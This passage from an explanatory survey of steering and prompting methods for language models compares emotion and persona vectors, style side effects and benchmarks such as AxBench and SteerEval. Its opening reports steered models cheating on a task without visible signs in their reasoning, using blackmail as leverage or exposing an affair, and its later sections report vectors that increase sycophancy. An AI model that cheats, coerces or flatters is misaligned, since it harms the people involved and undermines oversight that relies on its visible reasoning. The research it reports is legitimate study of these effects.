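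The model's behaviour could change without a visible change in tone. Adding "desperate" made it cheat more often on the summing task, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Subtracting "calm" produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Scoring the text alone would have detected the second intervention but missed the first.

Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but at higher strengths the rate fell, and the model instead exposed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

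Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being chosen would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile".

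Steering may have produced part of this effect by making the model misread some of the activities it chose. This experiment used vectors ten times as strong as those in the table. At that strength, the "blissful" vector made the model describe defrauding elderly people as brightening someone's day, without mentioning fraud.

#### Claims about feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues write that the model has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on human emotions and produced by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments do not address whether it does. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), repeats this caution but argues that reasoning about models as if they had emotions may sometimes be useful.

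The vectors also differ from human emotion in some ways. They mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, and the same vectors represented the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. The researchers found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant, though they might have missed one.

### Character traits

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) used a similar subtraction for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can extract a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. Subtracting the vector could correct unintended changes in character caused by further training. Developers can also use the vectors to monitor a model without steering it.

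The textbook describes later work that built vectors for the "Big Five" personality dimensions used in psychology, such as extraversion, with one vector for each end of a dimension. Researchers could combine these vectors to control several traits at once, but this does not guarantee that each vector will change only its own trait.

### Side effects between attributes

In Anthropic's study, the "calm" vector that reduced blackmail and cheating also made the model more sycophantic, as did the "happy" and "loving" vectors. Subtracting any of the three reduced sycophancy but made replies harsher. When asked about paintings that supposedly predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with the "loving" vector added it called them a "profound gift".

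Side effects also occur with ordinary requests. Suppose a user asks for a less formal version of a text, and the model also shortens it and simplifies its vocabulary. With invented scores from 0 to 1, the result might look like this:

| Attribute | Original | Requested | Obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Length | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

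Chang and colleagues split the error in such a case into two parts. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Here formality fell by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The other part, which they call orthogonality, is the share of the actual movement at right angles to the request:

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.1^2}}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2}} \approx 0.60.$$

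A perfect rewrite would score 0 on both measures. A rewrite that changed only length and vocabulary would have an orthogonality of 1.

Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of all the models tested on single attempts, at 0.718. At that value, a text moves slightly further in unrequested directions than in the requested one. Larger models had nearly as many side effects as smaller ones. Telling the model not to change anything else did not solve the problem.

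This measure also includes errors that few people would call side effects. Most requests in the study concerned three of the four attributes, and changing the requested attributes in the wrong proportion counts as sideways movement. This happens, for example, when a user asks for a much longer and slightly more formal text and the model changes length and formality by the same amount.

A simpler test gives clearer evidence of side effects. When asked only to make texts harder to read, Llama-3.3-70B also made them more formal. Harder texts are usually more formal, but the formulas allow one property to change without the other. The median error was 0.535 for requests that went against this pattern, such as those for harder but less formal text, and 0.404 for requests that followed it.

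Reinforcement learning made the smaller Llama model much more accurate overall, but it is less clear whether it reduced side effects. Chang and colleagues measure these with an orthogonality score, where lower is better, and report that training narrowed the gap between easy and hard requests from 0.114 to 0.005. Most of this came from easy requests, where the score worsened from 0.216 to 0.322. On hard requests it improved only from 0.330 to 0.317. However, the untrained model often changed the text little, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

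### When "friendly" means less professional

In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the one-word styles that developers put in system prompts. They took 13 common styles, including "friendly", "professional" and "expert", from 125 papers on chatbots. Eight models, including GPT-5-mini, answered messages with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly". Another language model then judged which of the two answers showed a given style more strongly. If the instruction had no effect on that style, the judge should choose the answer written with the instruction half the time.

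Asking for a style usually had the intended effect, but it also changed other styles. Across all pairs of different styles, the win rate differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made answers seem less professional in six of the eight models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly answer won on professionalism in 37.6% of comparisons.

These effects could run in only one direction. In everyday conversations, asking for helpful answers also made the answers more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful. Cho and colleagues suggest that helpful answers often include friendly offers and follow-up questions, while an instruction to be outgoing may encourage sociability over help.

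They then chose the most notable side effect for each model in task-oriented and everyday conversations and tried four ways to correct it. These were naming both styles in the prompt, as in "friendly but professional", adding a steering vector, training the model to imitate answers to the combined prompt, and training it on pairs in which such an answer was the preferred one. The table gives the average change in win rate, in percentage points.

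| Correction | Requested style | Side effect, in the desired direction | Cases where the side effect ended up corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming both styles in the prompt | −13.5 | +28.5 | 87.5% |
| Steering vector | −21.9 | +19.2 | 50.0% |
| Training on examples | −22.1 | +26.6 | 83.3% |
| Training on preferred answers | −26.9 | +29.8 | 50.0% |

Every method weakened the requested style on average, and the simplest one weakened it least. The comparison is slightly uneven because the first row covers all eight models, while the other rows cover only the six that the researchers could modify. The trade-off had exceptions, such as Gemma 4 E4B, which could become more efficient without seeming less expert.

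Some conflicts between attributes may depend on what words such as "professional" mean. Friendly answers used more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", and the judge tended to find such answers less professional. A reader who expects warmth from a professional might disagree. Reading difficulty and formality, as Chang and colleagues measured them, don't have this problem because fixed formulas define both.

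### Settings in chat products

Companies now offer some of these styles as settings. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave developers a verbosity setting with three levels. That November, it let ChatGPT users choose among personalities that included Friendly, Professional and Efficient.

Cho and colleagues tested the same three words on GPT-5-mini, but as one-line instructions in a system prompt. A product setting may use much longer instructions or special training, so their results give reason to expect side effects from these personalities but don't measure those effects.

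Length is easier to check than personality because a program can count the words. To keep length from influencing the judge, Cho and colleagues asked for answers of "around" a given number of words, based on the length of the model's usual answer to the same message. Styled and neutral answers were then similar in length and close to the requested number.

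## How the methods compare

Most of the studies described so far compared methods of the same kind, such as two steering vectors. Since 2024, researchers have also compared different kinds of method on the same models, and prompting has performed best in most of these comparisons even though it requires the least access to the model. The table shows the practical differences.

| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each token | Continuous strength? | Guarantee |
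|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text sent to the model | Attention to the added prompt tokens | No, only through wording | None |
| Control codes | Training data and weights | Almost none | Only in the steps used in training | None |
| Decoding-time methods | Next-token probabilities; for PPLM, also activations and weights | From one addition to several runs of a large model | Yes | Only for rules a program can check token by token |
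| Steering vectors | Activations | One addition per steered layer | Yes | None |
| Feedback controllers | Activations | A measurement and an addition per steered layer | Yes | At most for the sensor's score, sometimes only in an idealised model |

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, compared prompting with FUDGE, DExperts and other decoding-time methods on models with 7 billion weights. Three people rated each text from 1 to 10. On Mistral Instruct, asking for a positive continuation scored 8.11 for positive sentiment, while FUDGE scored 7.49. For avoiding toxicity, prompting scored 7.86 and FUDGE scored 7.35. Continuations written by one of the researchers scored 8.04 for sentiment and 7.92 for avoiding toxicity, so the prompted model did about as well as a person.

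Prompting did less well on counting tasks. It produced exactly two sentences 92% of the time, while NeuroLogic, a decoding-time method that extends each candidate token into a likely continuation and scores the result, did so every time. When the target was exactly five words, prompting succeeded in 12% of cases and NeuroLogic in 3%. Neither method ever produced a text with exactly two verbs.

### AxBench

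*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning (further training) with steering vectors on a much larger scale. It used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with interventions at two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the steering and fine-tuning methods could learn from 72 responses that contained it and 72 that did not. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, which went before the user's request.

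The models then answered ordinary requests, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5. One with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing, so a method can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept often. The table gives the average over the two layers.

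| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (small trained changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA (small trained changes to weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The steering vectors did worse than prompting despite more tuning. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on half of the requests and used the best one on the other half, but they gave prompting a single attempt. Prompting also worked better on the larger model than on the smaller one, while difference-of-means steering did not.

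The same directions detected concepts well. Given one text with a concept and one without, the linear probe scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, slightly more often than a prompted model did. A direction that is good for detecting a concept can therefore be poor for steering the model toward it. This matters for feedback controllers such as LiSeCo, which uses a probe's weights both to measure the activation and to move it.

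A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to split activations into many features, each with its own direction. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated this method. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, the method scored close to LoRA, though LoRA scored below prompting on both models.

### Broad goals and exact words

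AxBench took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, which often refer to particular words rather than to broad qualities such as enthusiasm. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated broad qualities from particular words with a benchmark called SteerEval, which covers personality, sentiment and language features, each at three levels of detail. In one example, the goal is to express enthusiasm at the broadest level, to use celebratory emphasis at the next, and to include the word "hooray" at the finest.

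Each level of each domain has eight concepts, with 70 training questions and 30 test questions per concept. GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers on the same three criteria as in AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. The table gives the harmonic means for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Broad goal | Manner | Exact wording | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
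| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| RePS (a trained vector) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |

For broad goals, both steering vectors matched prompting. For exact wording, the difference-of-means vector did barely better than no steering. The paper's text gives the drop from broad goals to exact wording as 2.76 to 0.07, which doesn't match the averages of its detailed scores. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, except that a prompt with three examples beat every vector even for broad goals.

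This is probably partly because a fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token. Many words can make a text enthusiastic, so small pushes add up, but "hooray" has to appear once, in a suitable place. Suppose its probability is one in a million at most positions. For an even chance of appearing in a 100-token reply, it needs a probability of about 0.7% at each token, so the vector has to multiply its odds by about 7,000. Where its probability was already one in a thousand, the same push would raise it to almost 90%, and the model would write "hooray" again and again. With a prompt, the model can look up the required word, use it where it fits and take into account that it has already appeared.

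The way a program computes the vector may also matter. SteerEval's paired answers differ in as few words as possible. If the program averages activations over all tokens, as AxBench did, a difference confined to one word in a hundred nearly disappears, whereas a difference in enthusiasm remains because it affects many tokens. The trained vector is also a fixed direction, and its score of 1.92 supports this explanation, as do Subramani and colleagues' vectors for single sentences. A fixed vector can therefore make a model produce exact wording, but subtracting averages is a poor way to find a vector that works across many prompts.

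### Adding a topic and removing toxicity

The results also depend on whether the user wants to add something to the output or remove it. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues tested both in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), using four models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They tested the base version of each model, which had learned only to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version. To test adding, they tried to make the models mention one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, when given prompts such as "Tell a story". To test removal, they tried to reduce toxicity after prompts written to provoke it.

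Prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding concepts, and the three steering methods were better at removing toxicity. When steering succeeded in adding a concept to a base model's output, the text was often repetitive. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". On instruction-tuned models, the steered texts were mostly indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Toxicity still fell in these models, but by less than in the base versions.

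The failure on instruction-tuned models seems to conflict with SteerEval, where vectors worked well on such models for broad goals. The results may differ because SteerEval asked questions related to the attribute, so the model could express it while answering. A request to imagine a world has nothing to do with carrots, and a model trained to follow instructions closely may stay on topic despite the steering.

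Macocco and colleagues tested removal only for toxicity, and only against simple prompts. They suggest that prompts found by an automatic search might do better.

### Imitating a prompt

Since prompting works so well, a steering method could try to copy a prompt's effect on the activations. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write a response under a prompt that asked for a certain trait. They then ran the model over the same response with and without that prompt and subtracted the activations to get the prompt's effect at each token. The effect was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the response could have taken a different turn, and close to zero at many other tokens.

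Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), therefore learns how hard to push at each token. It replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + \alpha\,\lambda(h)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w^\top h + b),$$

where $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ the overall strength, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Suppose $w = (1,0)$ and $b = -2$. An activation of $(5,1)$ gets a push of 3, and an activation of $(1,4)$ gets none. Like the decoding-time methods, PSR uses feedback without a target value.

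In one version, training adjusts the vectors at all layers to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. For the persona tests, the training data included only coherent responses that showed the trait, so training excluded cases where the prompt had failed.

On AxBench concepts from one layer, this version scored 0.871 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A constant push at every layer, trained the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053, while the original difference-of-means vectors scored 0.178 and 0.322. Most of the gain over those vectors therefore came from better training and steering at every layer, rather than from varying the push from token to token. PSR also had example responses written by a more capable model, which the prompted model did not see. On Gemma-2-2B, PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant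 to the request.

A second test measured how strongly a model expressed three traits, including sycophancy, with coherence held at the level prompting achieved. On Qwen2.5-7B, PSR scored 83.9 and prompting scored 71.6. On two Llama models, PSR led prompting by a point or less.

These experiments also bear on how close a steered activation can come to a prompted one, a question Mishra and colleagues left open. In the sycophancy experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, PSR's activations from the tenth layer onward were closer to those under the original prompt than the activations under a differently worded sycophancy prompt were.

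Format instructions were harder to imitate. A program checked whether responses obeyed instructions such as a required number of sections. The table gives the percentage that obeyed, using a version of PSR that steers one layer and is trained to make the desired responses more probable.

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
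| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| PSR | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Prompt and PSR | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

Some instructions contain a number, and a single steering vector for "use several sections" cannot specify two sections in one case and three in another. Combining steering with prompting beat prompting alone on every model, by 7 to 24 percentage points, but it made the text less coherent by up to six points out of 100.

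### Steering only the beginning

Prefix Steering, the method in *One Token Can Be Enough*, copies a different feature of prompts by acting only at the start. It adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt and sometimes at the first few generated tokens. Later tokens can still attend to the altered activations, and the first words generated under steering remain in the text. In one example, steering a single token led the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal.

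The paper shows that, in a single attention step, changing an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. Suppose the last token has attention weight $a_t$ and value $v_t$, and an added prompt token would have $a_p$ and $v_p$. A steered last token can replace both if its new weight and value are

$$a' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

For example, let the last token have weight 2 and value 1, and the prompt token weight 3 and value 6. A single token with weight 5 and value 4 gives the same weighted sum, 20, and the same total weight. This requires a direction that changes a token's weight without changing its value.

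The proof covers the output at only one position. A later token may give the same two tokens different weights, and the error grows as its activation gets further from those where the match is exact. Longer prompts are harder to match. The result therefore motivates Prefix Steering more than it justifies it, especially since the method uses difference-of-means vectors rather than the ones constructed in the proof.

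A stronger intervention can partly make up for steering fewer positions. If five positions receive equal attention, steering one of them at strength 0.5 has roughly the same effect on the next attention step as steering all five at 0.1.

The experiments used four models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 3 families, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights. The tasks covered refusal of harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness, and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. For each task, the researchers chose the layer and steering strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on an ability test.

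Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering every token, with less loss of ability. It even affected the format of the final answer, which came after the model's written reasoning. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, the usual format for mathematics. Steering did better on refusals and on unboxed answers, possibly because the prompt did not overcome the models' strong tendency to box their answers.

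### How far to trust the comparisons

Language models judged most of these tests. To check their judge, Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced each one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the judge was 0.78 on whether the concept was present, 0.62 on fluency and 0.46 on whether the text followed the instruction. Agreement on toxicity, based on 200 texts, was 0.86. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the large gaps in AxBench and SteerEval, but they could explain a difference such as 1.120 against 1.075. Those two benchmarks used other judges, so this check supports their scores only indirectly.

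Perplexity is an even weaker basis for comparison. Across Macocco and colleagues' experiments, its correlation with judged fluency was zero, partly because some fluent but original text had high perplexity. The share of distinct words in a text correlated with judged fluency at 0.81. Earlier claims that a steering method preserves fluency are often based on perplexity alone.

All the models in these comparisons are small by current standards. The evidence suggests that prompting's lead at adding concepts would grow with model size. In AxBench, prompting did better on the larger model, and Macocco and colleagues found that steering became less effective as models grew. But steering does work on at least one much larger model, since Anthropic's emotion vectors had large effects on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That study did not compare steering with prompting.

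Instruction tuning also favours prompting, since it trains a model to follow instructions. The comparison is therefore realistic for chatbots but less informative about base models. Neither AxBench nor SteerEval included decoding-time methods or the feedback controllers described earlier, so it is unclear how those would rank.

Finally, these benchmarks measure whether a quality is present, not whether its amount matches the request. They therefore do not test whether steering's continuous strength setting, one of its main attractions, controls that amount more accurately than a carefully worded prompt.

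### When another method is preferable

Prompting is the sensible first choice for adding a topic, a style or a particular word. The best evidence for starting with steering instead is on toxicity, where Macocco and colleagues found that all three steering methods beat simple prompts. Steering is also worth trying when the desired output goes against the model's usual behavior, though the evidence comes mainly from tests of Prefix Steering, and a better prompt might have worked too.

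If the output must obey a rule that a program can check at each token, blocking the tokens that would break the rule is better than either, because it rules out violations. In Skifstad and colleagues' experiments, a strong fixed steering vector damaged the model's knowledge. A feedback controller suits a developer who wants to avoid that damage and has a sensor they trust.

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing a model's weights when the effect should be permanent and apply everywhere, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. They base this on a review of published results, not on new experiments. They also warn that steering could interfere with a model's safety training and does not by itself guarantee safety or robustness.

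Developers who can access a model's activations can combine prompting and steering. In Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests, which a program checked, adding steering to a prompt improved results more, and more consistently, than replacing the prompt with steering.
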